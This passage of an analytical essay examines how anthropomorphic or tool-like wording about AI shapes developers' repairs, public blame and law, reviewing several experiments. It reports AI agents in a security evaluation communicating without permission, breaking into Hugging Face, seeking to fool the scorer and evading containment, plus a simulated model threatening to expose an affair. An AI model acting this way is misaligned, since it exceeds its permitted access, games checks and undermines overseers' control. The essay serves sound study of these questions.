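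Participants who treated a model as a tool made the decisions themselves and took responsibility for the results. They interpreted its errors as limitations of the tool or as misuse. When participants treated a model as a teammate, they expected it to contribute to the reasoning, and it became unclear who was responsible for an error. Some teams couldn't resolve this and dropped systems they thought would perform well. Others narrowed the model's task or added reviews until it was more like a tool. Participants still liked having something like a colleague for brainstorming, as long as a person made the final judgement.

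Calling the model a tool also has a drawback. If ChatGPT is a tool, then the lawyer who cited invented cases misused it, and the repair is a rule that someone must look up every citation. That rule is good, but it gives nobody a reason to ask why the model guessed.

One of the engineers told the interviewers, "The breakthrough wasn't making the model better. It was making the role clearer." Teams made the role clearer by changing what the model could do and who reviewed it, not just how they described it. If a team starts calling a model a tool and also gives a person a veto over its output, the veto is probably the more important change.

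A company's rules may also come first and shape how its developers describe AI. Freire and colleagues conclude in their review that how we describe AI systems influences the roles we allow them to occupy. But another engineer in the interviews began with the rules: "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." Someone who will have to answer for a mistake has good reason to give the model a limited role, and "tool" is the natural word for that role. In that case, the company's rules would explain both the word and the repair.

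The interviews can't show which of these two explanations is right. All participants worked at large, established companies with procedures for approving AI products, so there was little chance to see what developers call a model that needs no approval. The 15 who came back also read a summary of the pattern before commenting on it, which may have made them more likely to describe their own work in those terms.

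### Five assumptions

A metaphor could also affect developers who avoid the usual words, if it has already shaped their methods. Ibrahim and Cheng, who found that humanlike language was becoming more common in research abstracts, regard the wording as only the visible part of the problem. They identify five assumptions behind it, and for each they list work that does without it:

| Assumption | What it has led to | Neglected alternatives |
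|---|---|---|
| Humanlike methods are best for training | Cutting text into word-like pieces, reasoning in sentences | Working with raw bytes, or with the network's internal numbers |
| A safe model must reason about human values | Training on people's preferences and on written principles | Fixed limits on outputs, as in control engineering |
| Human tests measure what a model can do | Standardised exams and multiple-choice questions | Tests designed around how models learn |
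| Humanlike behaviour deserves human judgements | Talk of hallucination, flattery and deception | Treating the behaviour as role-play, or tracing it to the training data |
| People should deal with a model as they would with a person | Chat windows | Structured forms and guided steps |

The assumption about tests is close to what Kalai and colleagues complain about. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend an approach by McCoy and colleagues, who start from the problem that a system learned to solve. A language model learned to predict text, so it should do worse on tasks and wordings that are rare in its training data. Testers can look for failures there, which an exam written for people would give them no reason to do.

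A chat window can convey a metaphor without words. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) points out that chatbots take turns, display text as if someone were speaking and fill pauses with blinking dots. In January 2026, Claude's opening screen did warn that it could make mistakes, but in the smallest type on the page. The paper suggests using the pauses for animations that show how the system produces its text. Someone looking for a fault in the model would miss this possible repair for false answers, which the paper does not test.

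Using raw bytes would have helped with the extra D. Before text reaches a language model, a program cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DEEPSEEK, which becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. The model gets four numbers, and to count the Ds it must have learned separately which letters each number stands for. A model that works with bytes instead gets a number for every letter. In the standard code these are 68, 69, 69, 80, 83, 69, 69 and 75, so counting the Ds means counting the 68s. Such a model also handles spelling mistakes better, because DEEPSEAK differs from DEEPSEEK in one number out of eight, whereas its tokens might be quite different.

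Using single letters instead of tokens makes inputs longer, and longer inputs need more computing. DEEPSEEK takes up eight places as letters but only four as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This gives developers a reason to prefer tokens that has nothing to do with how people read. A person wouldn't divide the word that way. The usual programs build tokens from sequences of letters that often occur together, which is more like compressing a file than reading.

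Tokens are therefore a doubtful example of humanlike thinking in research, but a much better example of a cause that the word "hallucination" hides. Someone who hears that a model hallucinated a D is unlikely to ask how a program split the word.

Reasoning in sentences fits Ibrahim and Cheng's argument better, because it copies the way people explain their work. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that it also made models much better at difficult problems. They want researchers to stop relying on human comparisons by default, not to give them up entirely. Their examples show that other methods exist and sometimes work well, but not that a metaphor led researchers to neglect them. Cost, habit or lack of time could also explain the neglect.

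### Agre's impasses

Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field, argued in *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) that a metaphor steers technical work by putting some things at the centre of a field's attention and others at the margins. In his account, researchers turn the central part into methods, which work where the metaphor fits. The things left at the margins later cause a series of technical difficulties. Researchers try to solve each one using the same metaphor, until the work reaches an impasse.

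His main example was planning. AI researchers pictured the mind as an inner space, cut off from the outside world. So they wrote programs that built a model of the world, worked out a complete plan inside it and then carried the plan out. This worked for stacking blocks in a simulated room where nothing else moved. In a changing world, the plan soon went out of date, and there were far too many possible plans to search. Researchers responded by building faster planners and programs that replanned when they detected problems.

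Agre thought the trouble came from the picture of an inner space. In 1987 he and David Chapman had presented Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi chose each move based on what was on the screen, without making plans. It kept track of things by their role in what it was doing, such as the block it was about to kick.

The history of false answers follows a similar pattern. Tests rewarded correct answers and gave little or no credit for "I don't know". Researchers then treated wrong answers as a separate problem, called hallucination, and at first responded by adding tests for it. Kalai and colleagues expect even a perfect hallucination test to have little effect while the main tests still reward guessing. They propose changing how the main tests score answers so that models aren't penalised for expressing uncertainty.

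But you can't tell from an impasse whether the metaphor or something else is at fault. Neural networks began as a comparison with the brain, and by the 1970s most AI researchers had given up on them. Networks of the same general kind became the basis of today's language models with better training methods, far more data and much faster computers, so the comparison wasn't what had held them back. Someone who had applied Agre's advice in 1975 might well have dropped the right idea.

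### How to separate the word from the rule

Agre's history and the interviews show that particular descriptions accompany particular repairs. To find out whether a description changes a repair, researchers would have to assign descriptions to developers at random. Agre, Ibrahim and Cheng, and Vishwarupe and colleagues did not do this.

A fairly simple version of such an experiment could give 360 engineers the same file on a model that makes false statements, including sample answers, an outline of its training and the rules for marking its tests. A third of the engineers would read that the model hallucinates, a third that it guesses, and a third that it shows failure G0034, a meaningless label of the kind McDermott might have wanted. Within each group, half would also read that a named person has to answer for every false statement after release, and half would read nothing about responsibility.

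Each engineer would then divide a fixed budget between search, new marking, warnings to users and a delay to the release. If the description matters, engineers under the same rule should divide the money differently depending on which word they read. If accountability matters, the rule should affect how they divide it, whichever word they read. Afterward, the researchers would ask the engineers to describe the model in their own words. If those with a named person in their file called it a tool more often, that would support the idea that the rules influence which word people choose.

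Everyone needs to see the marking rules. Otherwise "guesses" would be a hint about the cause as well as a description, and the experiment would show only that engineers use information. With 120 people in each group, the design is large enough to detect a sizeable effect. If 30% of the engineers chose new marking after reading one word and 50% after reading another, about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

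The researchers should also carry out the chosen repairs and test each repaired model on new questions, since a word could change what engineers do without improving the results. A company could run a rougher version of this experiment in its ordinary work. Its fault-reporting system could randomly label each new false answer a "hallucination" or an "unsupported guess", and after a few months the company could compare what engineers had changed in response to each label.

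## Whether wording changes whom the public blames and what it wants done

Bender and Inie expect readers to overlook a company when its product is the subject of every sentence. Goedecke expects readers to blame OpenAI for its agents as readily as they would blame it for its interns. Researchers have tested several similar predictions about the public by giving people much the same facts in different words and comparing their answers.

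### A beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Some read a version that called crime a beast and others read one that called it a virus, with the same crime figures in both. In one of the experiments, 71% of the beast group wanted more enforcement, such as extra police, compared with 54% of the virus group. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

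Matthijs Maas, in his review for the Institute for Law & AI, adds that most people in both groups favored law-and-order responses. The metaphor changed only the size of that majority.

Gerard Steen, who had led the Amsterdam team's work on identifying metaphors, noticed that nobody in the experiments had read about crime without either metaphor, so the results couldn't show what the beast or the virus did by itself. In 2014 he and two colleagues published four experiments that added a group who read neither metaphor. In some versions they also removed the smaller metaphors that supported the main one, and in two of the experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

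Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had shifted since their first studies, so researchers had to sort the answers differently. When they did this, they found the effect again. Both sides could be right if the effect is real but small enough to disappear when researchers ask the question a little differently. Steen's result is also a warning for experiments on AI, because the subject of a text may move readers more than its metaphors do.

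### Dr. AI

Wording can shift blame through grammar as well as through metaphor. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an earlier experiment about a fire that started when a Mrs. Smith reached for a napkin. People read either that "she toppled the candle" or that "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team later got the same result.

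To see whether something similar happens with AI, Petersen and Almor gave students a story about Dr. AI, a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. AI "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users, and "made an error". In the instrument version, it "was designed" to give accurate advice from the company's data, and it "generated" the dangerous recommendation. The students rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, and how much experience they themselves had with AI. The researchers excluded people who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story, which left 122. These were their average ratings:

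| Responsibility of | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording did not appear to protect the company, which came out slightly worse on average in the agent version. But with only 57 students in one group and 65 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 8 points between the company's two averages, so the comparison would miss a modest effect.

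Petersen and Almor put little weight on the averages because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model that relies on the order of the ratings and lets the effect of wording vary with experience. Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the agent version, while more experienced students did not (p = 0.032). They also report that students held the company less responsible in the agent version (p = 0.036). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if wording made no difference. Both are slightly below the usual threshold of 0.05.

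For the company, the model's figure for wording alone points in the opposite direction from the averages. This could be because the model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, so the figure may describe people at one level of experience rather than the whole group.

Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from the effect of wording. This fits the ratings of the AI but not those of the company, where the reported shift was stronger among the more experienced students. Half the students rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or lower, so even the more experienced students did not necessarily have much. Experience made a much bigger difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of students gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

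The two versions differ in more than grammar. The company "created" Dr. AI in the instrument version but only released it in the agent version. The instrument version describes the medical data as the company's, while the agent version describes them as what Dr. AI knew. Only the agent version calls the recommendation an error. Regardless of grammar, a reader could reasonably hold a company more responsible for something it created and ran on its own data.

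### Eight pages of reading

A much larger experiment found that wording had almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Most of them read about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that choose what Netflix or Amazon suggests. The researchers prepared two versions of each set of articles. The anthropomorphic version said, for example, that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

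The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether participants thought people could lose control of AI, whether they thought it would replace doctors and teachers, and whether they thought it was good for society. To measure blame, the researchers described cases such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about allergies. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

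An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't give evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is one

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researcher has in mind. Suppose a coin lands heads in 5 of 10 tosses. A fair coin does this 24.6% of the time, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time does it 2.6% of the time, so the Bayes factor is about 9 in favour of the fair coin. Against a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the factor would be only 1.05, because that coin would produce the same result almost as often. Hou and colleagues had in mind effects of around an eighth of the answer scale. They counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one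 above 10 as strong.

With the two subjects combined, the factors favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with values from 3.8 to 9.2. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The factor for the developer's responsibility was 6.4, so someone who had thought an effect and no effect equally likely would now put the chance of no effect at about 86%. As with the slightly biased coin, a very small effect could still exist.

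The other 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI, including one on a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing. A single session of reading can change some opinions, and the subject of the articles mattered far more than whether they described models as "thinking".

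Even these articles didn't change whom people blamed. The evidence moderately favoured no change for the user and the developer, and was inconclusive for the AI. The finding on blame is a little less secure than the finding on society, because the articles about danger showed that the question about society could register a change, but nothing in the experiment showed the same for the rankings of responsibility.

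Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop, in which people who read anthropomorphic language start to write it. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after the reading. Those who read the anthropomorphic articles on language models didn't increase their use of such language any more than those who read the plain ones. The evidence for no difference was strong, with a Bayes factor of 18.

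Inie and Bender, two leading critics of anthropomorphic language, had already found something similar. In a 2024 study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, which led to their later list of replacement terms, they and two colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products. Anthropomorphic wording made no overall difference to how much people trusted the products. The study measured trust in products that hadn't failed, not blame for ones that had, but its result is evidence against the idea that such wording generally makes people more trusting.

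### Who chose the means

Readers change whom they blame when they learn who decided what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that took money by hacking bank accounts. They varied how much of the plan came from the system's user and had participants rate each party's blame from 0 to 100.

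| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Blame assigned to the AI rose by more than 25 points when it chose the means. Blame did not change further when the AI also chose the aim, even though it was seeking power in that story.

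Carro and Lagnado then added the system's developer to the story, a company that had either skipped the security tests or ignored the results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they judged the user less severely, even in a version where the user had also left the system unsupervised. This experiment supports Bender and Inie's advice to name the company, though for a reason they don't stress, since leaving the developer out mainly made participants judge the user more severely.

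One of Carro and Lagnado's comparisons changed how the AI was described but kept the events much the same. Some participants read about a single AI system, while others read about a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user was 50 with the single system and 28 with the two components. If that difference is real, technical detail, like mental language, can shift blame. But the two groups came from separate experiments, and the second was almost eight years older on average, so the evidence is weaker than if participants had been randomly assigned.

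A single word can also convey who chose the method. After the break-in at Hugging Face, some commentators said that an agent had gone "rogue", and someone who reads that is likely to assume that nobody told it to attack. Replacing "rogue" with a neutral word would therefore change what the reader believes happened, as well as the tone. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the facts fixed while they changed the wording. This is good experimental practice, but it also removed one of the main ways wording could affect blame.

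### Why the results differ

Hou and colleagues changed the wording of background articles and then asked everyone about failures described in the same terms. Petersen and Almor changed the description of the failure itself, as a reporter does by writing that Grok apologised. Their Dr. AI experiment is therefore closer to the news stories that worry critics, even though it is the weaker study. A better test would combine the two designs by giving several hundred people in each group a report of the same failure, with only the grammar differing between groups.

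Experience with AI may account for part of the difference. Petersen and Almor cite two studies by Kopp and colleagues on factory robots. Factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when they read that "Paul" waited patiently during the lunch break than when they read that UR-5 was in idle mode, but technology students didn't. The two studies' methods differed somewhat, so experience isn't the only possible explanation. Still, 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot, and many probably had firm ideas about AI before they read the articles.

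All of these people also read their text only once, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure over months might have a larger effect. Everyone in the plain-language groups had also already encountered anthropomorphic language. Americans already compare AI to a brain about as often as to a tool, and reading eight pages without "think" or "decide" can't undo years of hearing both words. The experiments show that a little more anthropomorphic language makes little difference today, but they can't show what people would believe if journalists and companies had never used it.

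### Blame with nowhere to go

People sometimes blame the AI itself, whatever wording they have read. This is a practical problem in court, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't pay anyone. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues published an experiment on where such blame goes. It shows what could follow when people blame an AI, but not whether anthropomorphic language causes them to, because the researchers didn't vary the wording.

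The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that offered it (the deployer). About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

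Three of the jurors had divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way the first time, but they reassigned the AI's 15% quite differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

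Juror A moved the AI's entire share of fault to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the deployer, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C moved it to the victim and the user, along with some of the deployer's share.

Nguyen and colleagues call this movement towards the victim or user blame leakage, and its frequency depends on how they measure it. If the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault, as juror A thought, leakage occurred in 73% of the divisions that had originally blamed the AI. If it is acceptable to scale up the other parties' shares in proportion, as juror B did, it occurred in 27%. The lower figure seems safer to quote as evidence of a problem, because in two of the four cases the researchers wrote the story so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, and a juror could sensibly refuse to move the AI's fault to the deployer.

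The difference between jurors could cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the user has nothing, and each defendant has to pay only its own share. The victim would collect $55,000 from the deployer under juror A's division and $30,000 under juror C's. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability as a legal repair when both the deployer and the user were careless. The victim could then collect everything except the victim's own share from either of them, which would be $90,000 under juror A's division and $75,000 under juror C's. This would help when blame moves to the user, but not when it moves only to the victim, as it did in about a quarter of the divisions that had blamed the AI.

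One juror's reasoning in the data-loss case is close to what Bender and Inie fear. This juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone, and gave the company no separate blame because the company hadn't been directly involved in the deletion. But jurors who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the experiment (the correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and could well be zero). The answer form may have led some jurors to blame the AI, since it listed the AI as one of the parties they could blame.

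### What people want done

Someone who blames a company for a failure might still oppose regulating it, so support for policies needs to be tested separately. The research behind FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) involved 8,255 people across the United States. The institute, a think tank that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, wanted people to see how AI can reproduce society's biases. Its researchers first tried out comparisons in interviews, including an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, the plot of a film and a rigged game. They also ran three surveys, with 7,867 adults in total, between July 2022 and March 2023. Most people in the surveys read a short message about AI, while a control group read nothing.

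The institute recommends the metaphors of an echo and an amplifier. According to its methods supplement, people who read that AI echoes the interests of the powerful agreed 6.5% more than the control group that biased generative AI causes harm. A message that used the echo metaphor without mentioning the powerful increased agreement by only 1.75%, which wasn't statistically significant. The amplifier metaphor reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4%.

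We can learn little from these results about the metaphors themselves. The messages state outright that AI results carry society's biases and cause real harm, so we should expect readers to agree with this more than people who had read nothing. To isolate the effect of the echo metaphor, the researchers would have needed a message that made the same claims in plain words, the kind of control Steen added to the crime experiments. The third survey alone tested 14 messages on several outcomes, and with that many comparisons we should expect a few to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

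The surveys also asked about policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, requiring independent audits of training data, and creating a federal regulator. The FrameWorks Institute reports no effect of its metaphors on support for any of these policies. The evidence on policy comes from interviews, where people who had read the amplifier metaphor suggested more government regulation, better training for programmers, media literacy lessons and notices about biased data. These answers suggest what the metaphor brings to mind, but people may mention regulation to an interviewer without wanting more of it than before.

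Some of the institute's other findings suggest that calling AI a tool may not direct blame to companies. It found that Americans tend to see technology as an objective tool for making life easier. When technology does harm, they blame "bad actors" who misuse it, not the companies that made it, and so they underestimate the need for regulation. The institute recommends adding that AI isn't aware or conscious, which calmed people who feared that AI would take over. But it warns that this may strengthen the belief that AI is objective and free of error, because something without human failings sounds more reliable.

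### How a comparison becomes law

A metaphor can affect policy by persuading a legislator or a judge, even if it doesn't persuade the public. Maas explains that courts, especially in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, decide new cases largely by comparing them with old ones. Extending an existing rule takes less work than writing a new one, and it lets judges settle a dispute without first agreeing on deeper principles. Lawyers therefore argue over which comparison fits.

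Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the systems as collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. If that is right, the output rearranges copied work. Others replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps no copy. If the second comparison holds, training may be fair use or fall outside copyright law altogether. The judge has to find out what the system stores, but the comparison affects which facts about it seem to matter.

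Legislators face a similar choice when they call AI a product. The word conveniently brings in an existing body of safety law. Maas notes that this law may fit badly, because it can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, as well as harms to people's rights that don't look like injuries to consumers.

Companies have sometimes tried to shift blame by treating AI as a person, as critics expect. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

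The same comparison can also increase a company's liability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if courts treated an AI system as an employee, its deployer would be liable for all of the system's fault. They cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two together, and the total of 64% put the employer above 60%, the threshold past which it could also have to pay for other defendants. Treating an AI system as a product can also make a company pay, since strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that anyone was careless. The European Union will apply such a rule to AI products released from December 9, 2026.

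Under the product comparison the victim has to prove a defect, while under the employee comparison the victim has to prove that the AI acted wrongly. A court using the employee comparison would therefore have to decide what reasonable care means for a machine. Some of the mock jurors did this without apparent difficulty. In the case of the leaked manuscript, one juror wrote that the developer and the AI "both showed lack of care", and gave the AI 2% of the fault.

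## How the OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in was described

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Writers have since told the story as the rise and fall of civilizations, as a freak combination of circumstances, and as a series of bad decisions by staff. Nearly all their information comes from the same few documents, so their accounts differ mostly in which details they selected.

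### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended each agent to work alone and offline. Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198.

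The agents weren't supposed to send messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the break-in. The researchers did the investigation for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, and spent six days at OpenAI.

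OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the company connected the break-in with its own agents. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on July 5, the company found a serious compromise of its own systems, made repairs and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents had a new message board the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI made the connection on July 20. An outside researcher later found signs that agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as May 13, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* in The Straits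 Times.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Within hours of setting up the July board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for a way around that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

### Civilizations, interns and a 64-day failure

OpenAI (2026) first described the break-in dryly, announcing on July 21 that it was working with Hugging Face on a "security incident during model evaluation". Livelier language followed within days. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites a news headline in which the technology had "acted on its own", and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) includes the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

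The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went much further in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, an August 29 essay meant to explain the incident in plain English. It described three civilizations inside OpenAI, compared two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and called others "brave comrades". After the first complaints, Patel added a defence, which Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes at length. Patel wrote that anyone who came across an alien species organising itself like this would call it a civilization, and that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without words for intention, motivation and collaboration.

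The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". Roberts's *Why AI Isn't Conscious* collects his line-by-line objections. Patel described the agents as "giddy with excitement", and Seth replied that they are lines of code and don't feel emotions. Seth thinks such language distracts people from demanding safeguards and finding out what was wrong with the software, and will encourage calls to give AI rights. Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, points out that neither of the two main reports mentions civilizations, and argues that the story draws attention away from the humans at OpenAI who failed to act on warnings. The economist Christian Catalini blames the race between AI companies, whose strongest incentive is to move fast, while security slows them down.

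Others thought the greater danger was what Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, called "insufficient anthropomorphism", as quoted in Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026). In Shevlin's view, someone who thinks of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. Goedecke likewise held that comparing the agents with people explains why the agents cooperated. Hurley looked for a pattern in who took which side and found none. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also works at Google DeepMind, wants researchers to stop using words like "suicide" for an agent's shutdown. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman calls the technology a tool, while a researcher who posts as roon recommends picturing "guys living in computers".

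In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare modern AI to the Homeric epics, which singers put together afresh each time from stock characters and situations rather than memorising them. On this view, an agent is something like a vast epic that can narrate itself and act out what it narrates. This is close to Marks and colleagues' idea of a network that has many characters available. It would explain why agents write about swarms and sacrifice even if they had not founded a society.

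Many engineers would have preferred less dramatic accounts. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem and wants accounts that read like a crash report. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues published the most detailed attempt at such an account in November 2026. Their paper, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describes 64 days of operational failures, from the first warning on May 26 to July 29, when OpenAI found a last copy of the model still running. They argue that the agents' output is simply the result of people's decisions, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence on its behalf.

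OpenAI's technical report gives another description, which takes the brittle-object view. It calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to come together.

Few of these people said what had failed, who was responsible and what to repair, so the table fills the gaps with what each description suggests.

| Description | What failed | Who is responsible | What to repair |
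|---|---|---|---|
| Agent civilizations | The agents' loyalty, which moved to the group | Mainly the agents | What agents aim at and how they organise |
| Rogue agents | Obedience | The agents | Containment, and a way to shut agents down |
| Overenthusiastic interns | Judgement | OpenAI, as it would be for its staff | Training and supervision |
| Outlier scenario | Models and safeguards, in rare conditions | OpenAI, in part | Broken tasks, and training for such conditions |
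| A race between companies | Security, which lost out to speed | The AI industry | Its incentives |
| Operational failures | Safeguards and decisions over 64 days | OpenAI's management | Rules for stopping a test, and liability |

### What the stories about agents leave out

An account with the agents as main characters has little room for June 27, when the most important event was advice from the on-call staff. The Indian Express' early September article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents carried on for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". That is wrong, because one team had seen some of the activity in May and responders had traced more of it in June. According to OpenAI, though, the leaders who dealt with the July 5 alert didn't know about the message board or grasp what the communication meant. So the people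 who approved the restart apparently lacked information that other employees had, a failure that changing an agent's character wouldn't repair.

The word "rogue" doesn't always draw attention away from the company. The Straits Times used it in the headline of an article largely about OpenAI's failure to notice the activity in May. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the break-in the "first autonomous agent cyber attack". Yet according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences.

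Patel's talk of sacrifice also fits the record poorly, though for a less obvious reason than Seth's. Some agents did take part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. But Wijk and colleagues report that many agents regarded themselves as "poisoned" because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. Poisoned agents were sometimes the ones that took the risks. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up very little, so this doesn't look much like heroism. The explanation still relies on the intentional stance, since it depends on what the agents expected, but it doesn't require bravery or brotherhood.

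### What the machine accounts leave out

The operational account is right about the decisions, but one error makes them look worse. In their entry for June 27, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues state that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on the board that responders had found. Wijk and colleagues counted those agents and messages on a later board, between July 8 and 13. The responders in June therefore let a much less dramatic situation continue, or at least no published figures show otherwise.

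Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. OpenAI's tests partly support this. The company later measured how readily its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had spent July 5 and 6 trying to control the agents by closing the routes it knew about, and they found new ones almost at once.

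Whether that counts against control depends on how serious the attempt was. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that safety isn't a property of the model alone. The Indian Express reports that they now concede that companies apply basic controls less well than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still don't think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were pursuing tasks that OpenAI had given them and humans could step in. The repairs seem a weak example of a serious attempt, since they left the monitors off and let the tests restart within two days.

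The agents' cooperation is harder to explain if they are described as machines. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* quotes Seth comparing an agent that follows its code to water running down a slope. That comparison gives no reason to expect agents to divide up work, set rules for vetoing plans or assign each other jobs, as these did. One agent, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* suggests that the agents were merely making the best use of their combined resources for the goal they had been set. But OpenAI had set each agent a separate task, so this doesn't explain why they combined their resources.

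The agents cooperated partly because those with impossible tasks had a common problem. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, so many could cooperate without caring about each other. OpenAI also trains some models to delegate work to other agents, and it believes this habit spread to situations where it hadn't allowed communication. Unauthorised communication became more frequent during one training run, and the research agents that set up the July board had been in training while the earlier board existed. Besides leaving the problem unfixed, the missed warning in May may therefore have given the models weeks of practice at communicating without permission.

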